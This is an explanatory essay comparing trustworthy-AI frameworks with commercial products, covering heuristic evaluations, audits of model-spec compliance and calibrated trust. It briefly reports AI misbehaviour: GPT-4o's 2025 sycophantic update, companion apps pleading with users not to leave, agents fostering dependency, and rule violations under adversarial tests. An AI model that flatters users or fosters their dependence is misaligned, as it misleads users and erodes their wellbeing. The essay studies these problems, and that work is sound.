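# Trustworthy and human-centred AI: what design principles demand and what commercial products do

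## What trustworthy and human-centred AI means, and who sets its principles

Human-centred AI is an approach to building AI that puts people's needs, abilities and control first and judges systems by their effects on people. Trustworthy AI, a related term that policymakers prefer, means AI that people can justifiably rely on because of its qualities and those of its maker. Since about 2018, governments, companies and researchers have published many documents on what such AI should be like. Most contain principles, which are general statements of what AI should respect or achieve, such as transparency or human oversight. Fewer contain design guidelines, which are specific enough for an evaluator to check whether an interface follows them.

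Both ideas owe a lot to human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and designs systems to suit them. Human-centred technology dates from the 1980s. By then, according to *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* (2023), technology-centred thinking was failing, and designers began to treat the human operator as an asset. HCI researchers turned this attitude into working rules. Jakob Nielsen's ten usability heuristics, from the 1990s, include keeping users informed about what the system is doing, behaving consistently, offering an undo and preventing errors. In a heuristic evaluation, a few experts check a product against a list like this. The method works well for ordinary software because a menu command does the same thing every time, for everyone.

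AI breaks those conditions. A chatbot can answer a question correctly and then, an hour later, answer it wrongly and sound just as confident. A recommender system shows each user a different page, so the evaluator's own screen shows only one case. AI systems can also change after release, because their makers update them or because their training data no longer match the world. In November 2023 the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, revised the definition of an AI system in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) to account for systems that keep evolving after deployment. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) gives an older example in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. Google Flu Trends predicted flu outbreaks so that health officials could send resources where they were needed. It did well at first, but its programmers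 had not anticipated how much search algorithms and users' behaviour would change, and Google withdrew the site after two years.

Some newer guidelines try to account for uncertainty in AI output. Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, extracted 44 aspects from 18 papers and sorted them into eight groups. Seven have familiar names (transparency, fairness, autonomy, privacy, accountability, safety, benefits and well-being). The eighth is "variance": the system should offer several outputs, make the differences between them visible, and lead users to expect imperfection. This advice seems to conflict with the older rule of consistency.

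### The frameworks, and whom they address

Shneiderman's framework, among the first systematic accounts of human-centred AI, criticises the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human, so more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman instead puts automation and control on two separate axes and argues that designers should usually aim for a high level of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated, yet it gives the surgeon finer control over an incision than an unaided hand would. Exceptions include airbags, which need high automation and almost no human control because nobody has time to intervene, and piano playing, which needs the reverse because the point is to get good at it.

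The framework also includes danger zones for excessive automation and excessive human control. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, the flight-control system of the Boeing 737 MAX. The remedies for excessive human control include devices that keep a drunk driver's car from starting. The framework's demands extend well beyond interface designers. Engineers should keep audit trails, managers should invite reports of failures, and independent bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers should oversee the result. Shneiderman argues from cases, and the most persuasive ones (cameras, lifts, surgical robots) involve fairly well-understood tasks. He placed the combination of high human control and high automation for complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier, and a general-purpose assistant has to handle such tasks.

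In Europe the reference text is the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text the following April. It lists seven requirements that a system should meet to count as trustworthy:

- human control: people can make informed choices, and someone supervises the system
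- safety: the system is secure and accurate, and has a fallback when something goes wrong
- privacy: it protects personal data, and only those with a legitimate reason can reach them
- transparency: people know that they are dealing with AI, and can trace and understand what it does
- fairness: it avoids unjust bias and is open to everyone, including people with disabilities
- benefit: it serves society, future generations and the natural world
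- accountability: someone answers for the results, and people can seek redress

In July 2020, after a pilot, the group added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a checklist for companies that develop or deploy AI. ALTAI is an attempt at operationalisation, which means turning a principle into features, tests, targets or procedures that a product team can implement. Companies assess themselves, so they have an interest in a good result. The EU's AI Act later introduced binding rules.

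The OECD's Recommendation has a wider reach. Ministers adopted it in May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and the G20 welcomed principles drawn from it a month later. It has five principles for "AI actors" and five recommendations for governments. AI actors are everyone who plays an active part in a system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. The OECD last revised the text on 3 May 2024, adding, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

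The American counterpart is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary framework for organisations that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's landing page, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), records a supplement on generative AI from July 2024 and a concept note on critical infrastructure from April 2026. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last edited on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework under the page's new heading. Version 1.0 remains the published version, and a revision is in progress.

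That revision shows how much the principles depend on who is in charge. In 2024 the OECD's governments, including the United States, added more about misinformation and an explicit reference to environmental sustainability to their principles. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. If NIST does so, a company that works from both documents will find that the American one no longer covers a topic the OECD treats as part of trustworthy AI, although neither the technology nor the evidence has changed.

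Companies write their own documents too. Google's People + AI Guidebook, first released in 2019, gives product teams advice on user needs, mental models, explanations, feedback and errors. Microsoft's HAX Toolkit is built around 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction. These design guides are the closest in this field to Nielsen's list, and their readers are people who decide what goes on a screen.

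With large language models, though, much of what the user experiences is the model's behaviour, which no designer draws on a screen. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore published documents about how their models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. Its rules cover conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, along with defaults for honesty, personality and style. An earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, emphasised customisability, transparency and intellectual freedom, within guardrails against real harm. Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, sets out the character and priorities it wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses the text in training. A company can only train a model towards a rule about behaviour and then measure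 how often the model complies, whereas a team can follow an interface guideline by building a button.

### What the frameworks share

The three public frameworks overlap heavily, though they file the same demand in different places.

| Demand | High-Level Expert Group on AI | OECD | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency and explanation | Own requirement | Own principle | Two characteristics: accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
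| Human control | Own requirement | Within the principles on rights and on safety | Within "safe" |
| Safety and reliability | Own requirement | Own principle | Three characteristics: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy | Own requirement | Within the principle on rights | Own characteristic |
| Fairness | Own requirement | Within the principle on rights | Own characteristic |
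| Accountability | Own requirement | Own principle | Shared with transparency |
| Benefit to people | Own requirement | Own principle | Not among the seven |

The table has no row for manipulation because none of the three lists has a heading for it. Their language about human agency and autonomy comes closest. The absence is notable for consumer chatbots. It probably reflects the period, since the drafters of 2019 had in mind systems that score, sort and recommend, and people did not yet hold long conversations with AI systems.

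The key words also mean different things in different sources. The European group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. "Ethical" here means respecting ethical principles and values, which is separate from obeying the law. NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI do not include lawfulness. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the NIST chapter that sets them out, treats validity and reliability as the base, and trustworthiness as a matter of degree that is only as strong as the weakest characteristic. The OECD defines five terms at the start of its Recommendation, but "trustworthy" is not one of them, so readers have to infer its meaning from the principles. The OECD wants AI to be trustworthy partly for a commercial reason, which is that trustworthiness helps AI to spread. Shneiderman chose the word "trustworthy" over "trusted" because people sometimes trust systems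 that do not deserve it.

Researchers also disagree about what trustworthiness means. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed papers from two leading AI ethics conferences. They screened 235 papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept 43, excluding, among others, those that discussed the need for it without defining, measuring or modelling it. They note that some scholars use the word for an objective property of the system and others for a user's impression of it. They conclude that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by those with the power to define it. NIST's current revision illustrates this.

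"Beneficial" is the vaguest of the three words. The OECD writes of beneficial outcomes "for people and the planet", such as augmenting human abilities and reducing inequality. The European group wants AI to benefit all human beings, including future generations. These are aims for whole societies, and neither source provides a test of whether a particular person is better off after using a product for six months.

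"Human-centred" has no agreed definition either, and the disagreement is well documented. *From human-centered to social-centered artificial intelligence* presents several definitions. Riedl treats it as a perspective in which designers should be aware that their algorithms belong to a larger system that includes people. Xu's definition has three components, one of which is AI that people find explainable, comprehensible, useful and usable. Landay requires attention to users, communities and society. Schmidt, whose definition appears in *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023), wants systems that benefit people, are transparent, explain their risks and benefits, and leave the user in control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) closely follows Shneiderman's view that AI should augment people instead of replacing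 them, and that more autonomy need not mean less control.

A product could meet one of these definitions but not another. If a company carefully studied the social effects of a video feed before building it, but gave viewers no way to adjust it, the feed could meet Riedl's definition but not Schmidt's. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (2025) searches systematically for a common core. The study collected attributes of human-centredness, consulted experts about those that turned up only moderately often, and added 11 of these to its list. It also surveyed the views of AI practitioners. The list is so broad, running from empathy to ethics to human factors, that almost any company could find something on it that its product already does.

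Shneiderman and Herrmann disagree about whether AI can be a teammate. Shneiderman insists that computers are not teammates or collaborators and that designers go wrong when they think of them that way. Herrmann includes membership of a mixed team among the roles AI can take, and would have people negotiate what the AI teammate does. Giving an assistant a name and a friendly manner looks like a mistake on Shneiderman's view but a legitimate choice on Herrmann's.

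### Where the demands conflict

Even a company that accepted every principle could not fully satisfy all of them at once, because some of them conflict. The OECD's principles, for example, say that people should get information about the factors and logic behind an output, and that this information should be plain and easy to understand. For a model with billions of parameters, any explanation that is easy to understand leaves out most of the causes. The OECD's wording allows for exceptions, since the duty applies only "where feasible and useful".

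The principles of personalisation and privacy conflict, sometimes within a single document. NIST advises developers to fit their descriptions of how a system works to the user's role, knowledge and skill. A system that does this automatically has to collect or infer facts about the user, but NIST also favours collecting less data to protect privacy. NIST itself identifies other conflicts. Making a model interpretable can reduce its predictive accuracy or weaken privacy, and techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which can affect fairness.

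Herrmann adds a conflict between safety and variance. A safe system gives the correct answer, whereas a system built for variance gives several and lets the user choose. The second design assumes that users can tell good answers from bad ones, but they often come to the system for help with that judgment.

Teams that apply the public lists of principles also have to work within a budget, though the lists do not include profit. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK about the seven European requirements, and six described a conflict between fairness and profitability.

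The frameworks offer little help with resolving trade-offs. NIST acknowledges that analysis can reveal a trade-off and its size, but that how to resolve it depends on the values at stake in the context. In practice, whoever is building the product makes that decision.

### One demand at four levels

A principle such as "be transparent" passes from a document to a product's users through four levels: the principle itself, the design guideline, the product feature and the effect on the user. The principle-practice gap is the difference between what AI should do according to an organisation or framework and what products and teams do. For transparency, this gap can arise at any of the three steps from one level to the next.

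Transparency is a broad principle. The OECD wants AI actors to give people a general understanding of what systems can and cannot do, make them aware when they are dealing with AI, explain where feasible what led to an output, and enable anyone harmed by an output to challenge it. The European group extends transparency to the business model. NIST distinguishes transparency, which concerns what happened in the system, from explainability, which concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability, which concerns why it reached that decision and what the output means for the user.

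A guideline has to be narrower than a principle so that people can check it. The first of Microsoft's 18 guidelines is to make clear what the system can do. This covers the first of the OECD's aims reasonably well, but it doesn't address the business model or help a rejected loan applicant who never sees the interface. A product could fully meet that guideline and still fall well short of the principle. Moving from principle to guideline is also hard. In the interviews by McCormack and colleagues, 13 of the 15 participants named the explainability of models as a key challenge, and eight complained of a lack of tools for assessing AI. The sample was small, came through the researchers' own contacts and included no machine-learning engineers, so the figures show that the difficulty is real but not how widespread it is.

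Next, a team turns the guideline into a feature, and compliance can become a formality. Many chatbots carry a fixed line near the text box saying that AI can make mistakes. The line is the same whether an answer is correct or invented, so it doesn't help the user judge the answer on the screen, yet an evaluator could reasonably count it as meeting a guideline about disclosing limitations. Shneiderman's cases are worse. Boeing's designers believed that MCAS could not fail, so the manual did not mention it and pilots got no training in how to override it. The name of Tesla's driver assistance, "Autopilot", suggests more capability than the car has. That name is part of the product, and it undermines any disclosure elsewhere in the car.

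The last step depends on the user, who may not notice a feature, understand it or act on it. Tesla's cars warned drivers to pay attention to the road, but in Shneiderman's account the design let drivers ignore the warnings, so their behaviour stayed the same. Herrmann wants other people, as well as the system itself, to help explain how an AI behaves, and notes that one person may trust an AI system because someone they trust does. If colleagues explain the system, users may understand it fairly well even though its interface explains nothing, and an inspection of the interface would miss that.

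Mehrotra and colleagues use a similar scheme, taken from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, that separates the values designers intend, the values a system embodies and the values people see realised in practice. The four levels split the second category in two, because a guideline that omits half the principle and a feature that satisfies a guideline only in form are different failures, and different people can fix them. Comparing the texts is enough to find the first failure, but finding the second requires inspecting the product or, for a language model, running many test conversations. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests for the second kind of failure, which measure how well OpenAI's models follow the company's written rules. A model could score perfectly on these tests and still leave users confused about when to believe it, which only a study of users would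 reveal.

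## Do products follow the design guidelines?

A heuristic evaluation is the cheapest way to compare a finished product with a list of guidelines, because it needs no customers and no help from the company. Nielsen and Rolf Molich published the method in 1990. For an AI product it usually goes like this:

1. The organisers choose a product or feature and a short list of guidelines, and give each evaluator examples of what following and breaking each guideline looks like.
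2. Each evaluator uses the product alone, as an ordinary customer would.
3. The evaluator goes down the list and decides whether each guideline applies to this product at all.
4. Where a guideline applies, the evaluator records what the product does, often with a screenshot, and rates how clearly this follows or breaks the guideline.
5. The team pools the records, removes duplicates and settles disagreements.

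Nielsen recommended two or three evaluators per product, provided they know both usability and the product. In the original method, evaluators look only for violations, but in the two studies below they also recorded where a product does well. In one of the studies, an evaluator marked down a navigation app for calling its suggestion the "best route" without giving the criteria. Another evaluator credited a competing app for labelling its suggestion "Fastest Route", which at least shows the driver why the app chose it.

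### Twenty products in 2019

Those two ratings come from *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), the study that produced Microsoft's 18 guidelines. The team started with 168 recommendations from products, articles and research papers, and grouped them into 35 concepts. It then discarded 15 of these, including "build trust", which was too vague to design for; "display output effectively", which was not specific to AI; and "establish that the bot is not human", which was too specific to one kind of AI. Eleven team members tried the remaining 20 on 13 products, then merged, split and cut them until 18 were left. One of those cut was the advice to be "especially conservative in the beginning", which nobody could detect in any interface.

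So the list contains what an inspector can see across the products that were popular at the time. That is sensible for a checklist, but the drawback is that the rule about bots, which covered only a small part of the market in 2019, would apply to most of the best-known AI products today. The rule is also close to the OECD's request that people know when they are dealing with AI.

The team then recruited 49 practitioners, mostly researchers and designers, through mailing lists at a large software company. Each spent about an hour assessing one feature of one product, such as an email filter or a music recommender. The published results do not name the 20 products, which fell into ten categories. After cleaning, the data contained 313 cases of a product following a guideline, 277 violations, 89 neutral ratings and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply.

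These totals don't amount to a 53% pass rate, because participants were told to look for examples of every guideline and earned up to $20 extra for screenshots. The team also deleted duplicates, so a problem that three people noticed counts once. The team mainly wanted to check that the guidelines were relevant and clear, and the totals serve that purpose well. The differences between guidelines are more useful for judging products.

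Three guidelines stood out as widely followed: make clear what the system can do, show information relevant to the user's current task, and remember recent interactions. Three others drew many more violations than applications:

- make clear how well the system can do what it does (one navigation app gave no indication of how accurate its time estimates were)
- make clear why the system did what it did (a shopper had "no idea why this is being shown to me")
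- provide global controls over what the system monitors and how it behaves (one autocomplete function had no settings to change)

Participants rarely thought that the guideline on explanations was irrelevant. They could imagine a useful explanation in most products and often couldn't find one.

Showing relevant information and remembering recent activity make a product more convenient, and companies already had the location data and usage histories to do both. Admitting error rates, giving reasons and handing over controls help the user question or limit the product. Commercial interest is therefore a plausible explanation for the pattern, although the study did not test it. Amershi and colleagues mention that explanations can be undesirable for business reasons. For example, if a search engine explained its ranking, web page authors could game it more easily.

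### Nine agents in 2026

The 2019 guidelines suit recommenders and filters better than systems that talk with someone for months or act on their behalf. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, wrote a new list for agents, by which they mean AI systems that can hold sustained conversations, use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. They searched one digital library for research since 2019, narrowed 216 records to 106 papers, and distilled these into 14 principles:

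- At the start, the agent should set accurate expectations, be only as human-like as the task calls for, and make clear what relationship it offers (an assistant or a companion, say).
- During use, it should negotiate control with the user, make its intentions visible, use social cues such as warmth appropriately, and interrupt only when the matter is urgent enough.
- Over time, it should adapt to the user's changing state, remember goals and values as well as past actions, actively prevent unhealthy dependency, and behave consistently.
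- When things go wrong, it should share the work of repair with the user, fit the recovery to the type of failure, and both explain and acknowledge the mistake.

Three evaluators applied the list to nine agents, spending about an hour and a half on each. They used each agent first as a newcomer and then as a returning user. They rated each principle they considered applicable from -2 (violated) to +2 (followed). An agent's score is the unweighted average of its ratings.

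ChatGPT scored highest, at +1.14. A product that "somewhat followed" every principle would score +1. Anthropic's chatbot Claude scored +0.64 and its programming agent, Claude Code, +0.43. Four agents scored below zero: the mental health app Ash (-0.20), the personal finance assistant Pine AI (-0.25), the academic search engine Consensus (-0.31) and Character.ai (-0.36), where people chat with invented characters.

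Preventing unhealthy dependency had the lowest average of all the principles, at -1.22. The nine agents' ratings for it totalled -11, where the worst possible total was -18, so at least two agents must have received the lowest rating. Making the relationship clear averaged -0.67, and remembering the user's goals and values averaged -0.50. The agents did best on the principles for the interaction itself and worst on those for long-term use.

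Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents in emotionally sensitive and high-stakes settings are the least aligned with the principles. Character.ai and Ash fit that description, but Consensus, which finds and summarises research papers, fits it less well and scores almost the same as Character.ai. The overall score is a plain average, so it treats poor onboarding as equal to a design that fosters dependency. It also allows a +2 on social cues to cancel out a -2 on dependency, even though they warn that strong social cues can make users more vulnerable. They recommend that preventing dependency, showing intent and setting expectations should be non-negotiable, which is hard to reconcile with averaging these ratings with all the others. For a companion app, the individual ratings are more useful than the overall score.

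The two studies are hard to compare because their guidelines differ. Products in 2019 often failed to tell users how well they worked, while the agents of 2026 generally set expectations well. This might be progress, but the 2019 list has separate guidelines for what a system can do and how well it does it, while a single 2026 principle covers both, so a tour of the features and a stock disclaimer might be enough for a good rating. Adherence to the memory guideline seems to have declined, from widely followed in 2019 to a score of -0.50 in 2026, but the requirement has grown from recalling a recent search to storing what a person values.

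### How much weight the ratings can bear

The 2026 scores rest on very few judgements. Each agent's rating on each principle comes from a single evaluator, and the paper doesn't report how often evaluators agreed. When all 14 principles apply, a one-step change in one rating moves an agent's score by 0.07. Ash's score of -0.20 appears to be a total of -2 over ten applicable principles, so two ratings one step lower would put it below Character.ai. The order of the bottom four therefore means little. The gap between ChatGPT and Character.ai is more reliable, because closing it would take about 20 one-step errors, all in the same direction. A consistent difference in strictness between evaluators could still account for part of it. The evaluators also seem to have belonged to the team that wrote the principles, and that team revised ambiguous wordings after seeing the ratings.

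Deciding whether a principle applies can matter more than the rating itself, because principles that don't apply are left out of the average. If one of Ash's ten ratings was a -2 and the evaluator had instead judged that principle irrelevant to the app, Ash's total and score would both have risen to zero. Participants in the 2019 study often got this step wrong. The organisers discarded 73 "does not apply" answers from participants who had merely failed to find an example and reclassified another 20 as violations, leaving 106.

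Some disagreements about scope arose because evaluators differed in what they could imagine. One participant thought that a navigation app could not be biased "unless users are biased against fastest route". Another noticed that the same type of product offered no way to set a walking speed, as if every user were healthy. Amershi and colleagues suggest using a diverse set of evaluators for this reason, but a team of two or three can include only a few perspectives.

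The short evaluations are a further problem. Several participants in 2019 said an hour was too short to tell whether a system adapts cautiously or holds back when it is unsure. The evaluators in 2026 had 90 minutes, although four of their principles concern long-term use. They also had trouble observing failures without provoking them, and the principle on fitting recovery to the type of failure applied to only four of the nine agents.

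The score of -1.22 for dependency is decent evidence that these products lack safeguards against it, but studies of users are needed to find out how many become dependent and how it affects them. In 90 minutes, an evaluator can see whether an agent flatters, overstates its abilities or leaves its role unclear, but cannot see anyone become dependent. Even some visible tactics are easy to miss. For example, certain companion apps answer a goodbye with a plea to stay, which an evaluator will see only by trying to leave.

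The larger uncertainty is whether following the guidelines benefits users. Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, tested part of this with 1,300 people from a crowdsourcing platform. They ran a separate survey for each of Microsoft's 18 guidelines. Participants read about two fictional office products that differed only in whether they followed the guideline. Some participants read about AI that worked well, and others about AI that worked less well. Two surveys failed because the difference between the products wasn't noticeable enough. The remaining 16 showed measurable effects on how people perceived the products, including their feelings and trust. People who preferred the product that followed the guideline often mentioned control, reliability or productivity. Some preferred the one that broke it, most commonly out of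 concern for privacy or trust.

This does support the guidelines, but it concerns first impressions of products that nobody used. In most of the surveys, the effect of following a guideline did not detectably depend on how well the AI worked. Designers might welcome this, since it suggests that good design helps even a mediocre system. But it could be a problem for trust, because a guideline that raises trust in a poor system as much as in a good one doesn't help people tell the two apart. Neither study of real products measured whether people did better work, made fewer mistakes or felt better with the products that scored higher.

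Zhu and colleagues answer two objections to their list. One is that much of the evidence is out of date, since many of the agents studied followed scripts or worked in a single domain. They reply that the principles reflect the structure of the relationship between a person and an agent, whatever the technology, and are more urgent for more capable agents. This is convincing for the general principles. For example, people need to know the limits of a language model even more than those of a scripted chatbot, because its errors are harder to spot. The reply is less convincing for narrower principles such as shared repair, which comes mainly from a single 2022 study of who should adapt when a chatbot does not understand a user's phrasing. Language models misunderstand phrasing far less often.

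The other objection is that principles are too vague to guide engineers, who are used to benchmarks. The paper accepts that principles alone are not enough and proposes using them to decide what to measure. For shared control, a tester could check whether users can inspect, interrupt, override or redirect what the agent does. For dependency, a tester could count instances of flattery, overclaiming and unclear boundaries. These tests would be better than a rating from -2 to +2, but they have not yet been run on the nine agents. The 2019 team dealt with vagueness by banning conjunctions when drafting its guidelines, so that a designer could say clearly whether a product met each one. The 2026 principle on relationships calls for an explicit role, a learning period and structured onboarding, so readers cannot tell from a low rating which of them was missing.

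### Whether models obey their makers' rules

An evaluator with 90 minutes can read only a tiny sample of what a chatbot might write, so researchers have automated compliance checks for rules about model behaviour. They split a company's published rules into separate statements and have a language model write prompts that test each one. They then collect the tested model's answers and use another model, the judge, to assess whether each answer complies.

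*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did this for 16 models from six developers, using 2,360 prompts. Its central measure uses each company's own model to judge compliance with that company's rules, so the company can't easily object that the judge was biased against it. On this measure, Anthropic's models complied 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%. The paper's headline figure of "up to 20%" is the gap between the best and worst company, not a violation rate, which would be about 18% for Anthropic and 36% for Google. Google's result also needs a caveat, because the rules used to test its models came from a 2022 research paper on an experimental chatbot called Sparrow.

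OpenAI's own tests, which Guo and Wolfe published in March 2026, gave similar or better results. A GPT-5 model graded answers to 596 prompts from 1 to 7, and only 6 and 7 counted as compliant. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The prompts are mostly everyday requests, with no tricks. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important a rule is or how often a situation comes up.

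Rhodes and Singer (2026), who work at the company Confidential Core AI, report less favourable results in *BMMS*. They tested each rule four times: with a direct request, within a scenario, in a borderline case and under adversarial pressure. GPT-4o failed 36.2% of the tests on rules in OpenAI's Model Spec that use words like "must", and broke 70.7% of those rules at least once. Two Claude models, tested against the equivalent rules in Anthropic's constitution, broke 0% and 9.1% of them.

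Much of the 70.7% comes from counting a rule as broken after a single failure in four attempts. A model that failed 36.2% of tests at random would break about 83% of the rules at least once. GPT-4o was also 16 months old when OpenAI published this version of the Spec. The newer GPT-5.5 failed 31.7% of a smaller set of tests, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. Age doesn't fully explain the results, because the two Claude models failed only 22.0% and 23.2% of those same tests, even though Anthropic did not build them to follow OpenAI's document.

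The companies' results can't be compared directly either, because Anthropic's constitution is easier to satisfy in these tests. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with no connection to either company, scored 12.3 points higher on the constitution than on the Model Spec, and so did GPT-4o. After adjusting for this, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that models follow their own maker's document better than another company's.

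The results also depend heavily on which model judges the answers. Rhodes and Singer used a Claude model as their main judge and had models from Google and OpenAI re-mark a sample of the same answers. The table gives the share of tests of "must" rules that each model failed on its own maker's document.

| Model tested | Claude as judge | Google model as judge | OpenAI model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
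| GPT-4o | 35.0% | 22.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.4% |

The OpenAI judge was the strictest on OpenAI's own GPT-4o, so favouritism is unlikely to explain that model's poor result. The choice of judge hardly changes the ranking of models, but it can nearly double GPT-4o's failure rate. Anyone quoting a single percentage from an audit like this should name the judge.

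Judges disagree partly because the rules can be interpreted in different ways. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave five OpenAI models requests in which two values conflicted, and had three judge models check the answers against the Model Spec. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Among the scenarios where the five models' answers differed most, a majority of judges found fault with all five answers in 9.7%. That figure rose to 49.4% when an objection from any one judge was enough.

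Sometimes the judge applies a rule correctly, but the rule itself is flawed. The Model Spec tells models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to stick to disclaimers and generic advice. In an emergency scenario from Ahmed and colleagues, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them all as non-compliant, although most people would want a chatbot to give those instructions.

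Other rules contradict each other outright. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, extracted 405 rules from the Model Spec and confirmed five conflicts between them. In one, a user asks for explanatory comments in code that contains a syntax error, and wants only the code back. One rule forbids changing anything the user did not ask to change, and another requires code that runs, so every answer breaks a rule. OpenAI's developers responded well to the report and began discussing the conflicts internally. There are probably more than five, because the search compared only rules of equal authority and there was no way to tell what it missed. Still, outright contradictions look too rare to explain failure rates of 10% to 30%.

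OpenAI's tests reduce some of this ambiguity by attaching a short note to each prompt on what compliance means in that case. Human reviewers check the notes, which makes the grading more reliable. But the company is still deciding what its own rules require, and an outsider might read them differently.

Anthropic publishes less detail. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document and that Anthropic will be open about the differences, for example in system cards, the reports that come with new models. The system card for Claude Opus 5 says that the model scores "particularly high" on adherence to the constitution in Anthropic's automated audit. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, distinguishes evidence about how models behave from evidence about the processes that developers follow, and finds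 significant gaps in what is public. All the audits above provide evidence about behaviour. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy, although the Model Spec prohibited this. An outside audit could have caught the flattery, but only OpenAI was in a position to know the cause, which it later said was the way it had weighted feedback signals in training.

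## Trust that matches how reliable the system is

A chatbot can follow all its maker's rules and still get a drug dose or a court case wrong, so users have to decide how far to believe each answer. Researchers studied that decision in pilots and factory operators long before chatbots existed. A common starting point is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that separates trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the person's behaviour, or what they do with the system's output.

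People can trust a system without relying on it, for instance because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. They can also rely on advice from a source they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls a model trustworthy if it can keep a particular "contract", such as answering correctly or treating people of different races alike. Anyone who calls a model trustworthy should therefore name the contract, since a model that corrects grammar reliably may be bad at choosing a medicine.

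How much people say they trust an AI is a weak guide to how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a trust questionnaire explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in a chatbot's answer to evidence. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but their reliance on it did not change significantly.

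### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Lee and See distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation where it fails, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would help. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted the navigation system too much and did not intervene when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted automated controllers too little and lost much of the benefit by rejecting them.

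The design goal is calibrated trust, or trust that matches what the system can do. It should match for each kind of task, not just on average. Suppose a chatbot is right about 99% of grammar questions and 60% of questions on case law. A user who asks equal numbers of both expects it to be right 80% of the time on everything. That expectation is almost exactly right on average, but the user will doubt good advice on grammar and accept bad advice on law. Lee and See say that such trust lacks specificity, because the user trusts all of the system's functions equally.

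Jacovi and colleagues add that trust is warranted only if the system's real quality causes it. A polished interface can also cause trust. That trust will often be correct by luck, because well-funded products tend to have both good interfaces and good models, but it will stay high if an update makes the model worse. They propose measuring users' trust, making the model better or worse, and then measuring trust again. The size of the change shows how much of the trust was warranted.

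Sellers may want something other than trust that matches reliability. Schemmer and colleagues point out that an adviser with something to sell wants customers to accept more advice, whether or not they can tell good advice from bad. Jacovi and colleagues concede in a footnote that some organisations may not care whether trust is warranted unless regulators make them. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, interpreting the companies' motives from outside, suggests that dropping medical disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and so increases use.

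Even a well-meaning company can be misled by its own customer surveys. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which people shopping for a car found a language-model search tool more satisfying than ordinary search, even when their decisions were less accurate. The seller's and the user's interests are probably most aligned where errors become apparent quickly and customers blame the product.

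### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. To measure it, Schemmer and colleagues ask people to answer a question, show them the AI's advice and let them answer again. This gives two figures:

- **Relative AI reliance:** among the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which the person switches to the correct answer.
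- **Relative self-reliance:** among the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person keeps the correct answer.

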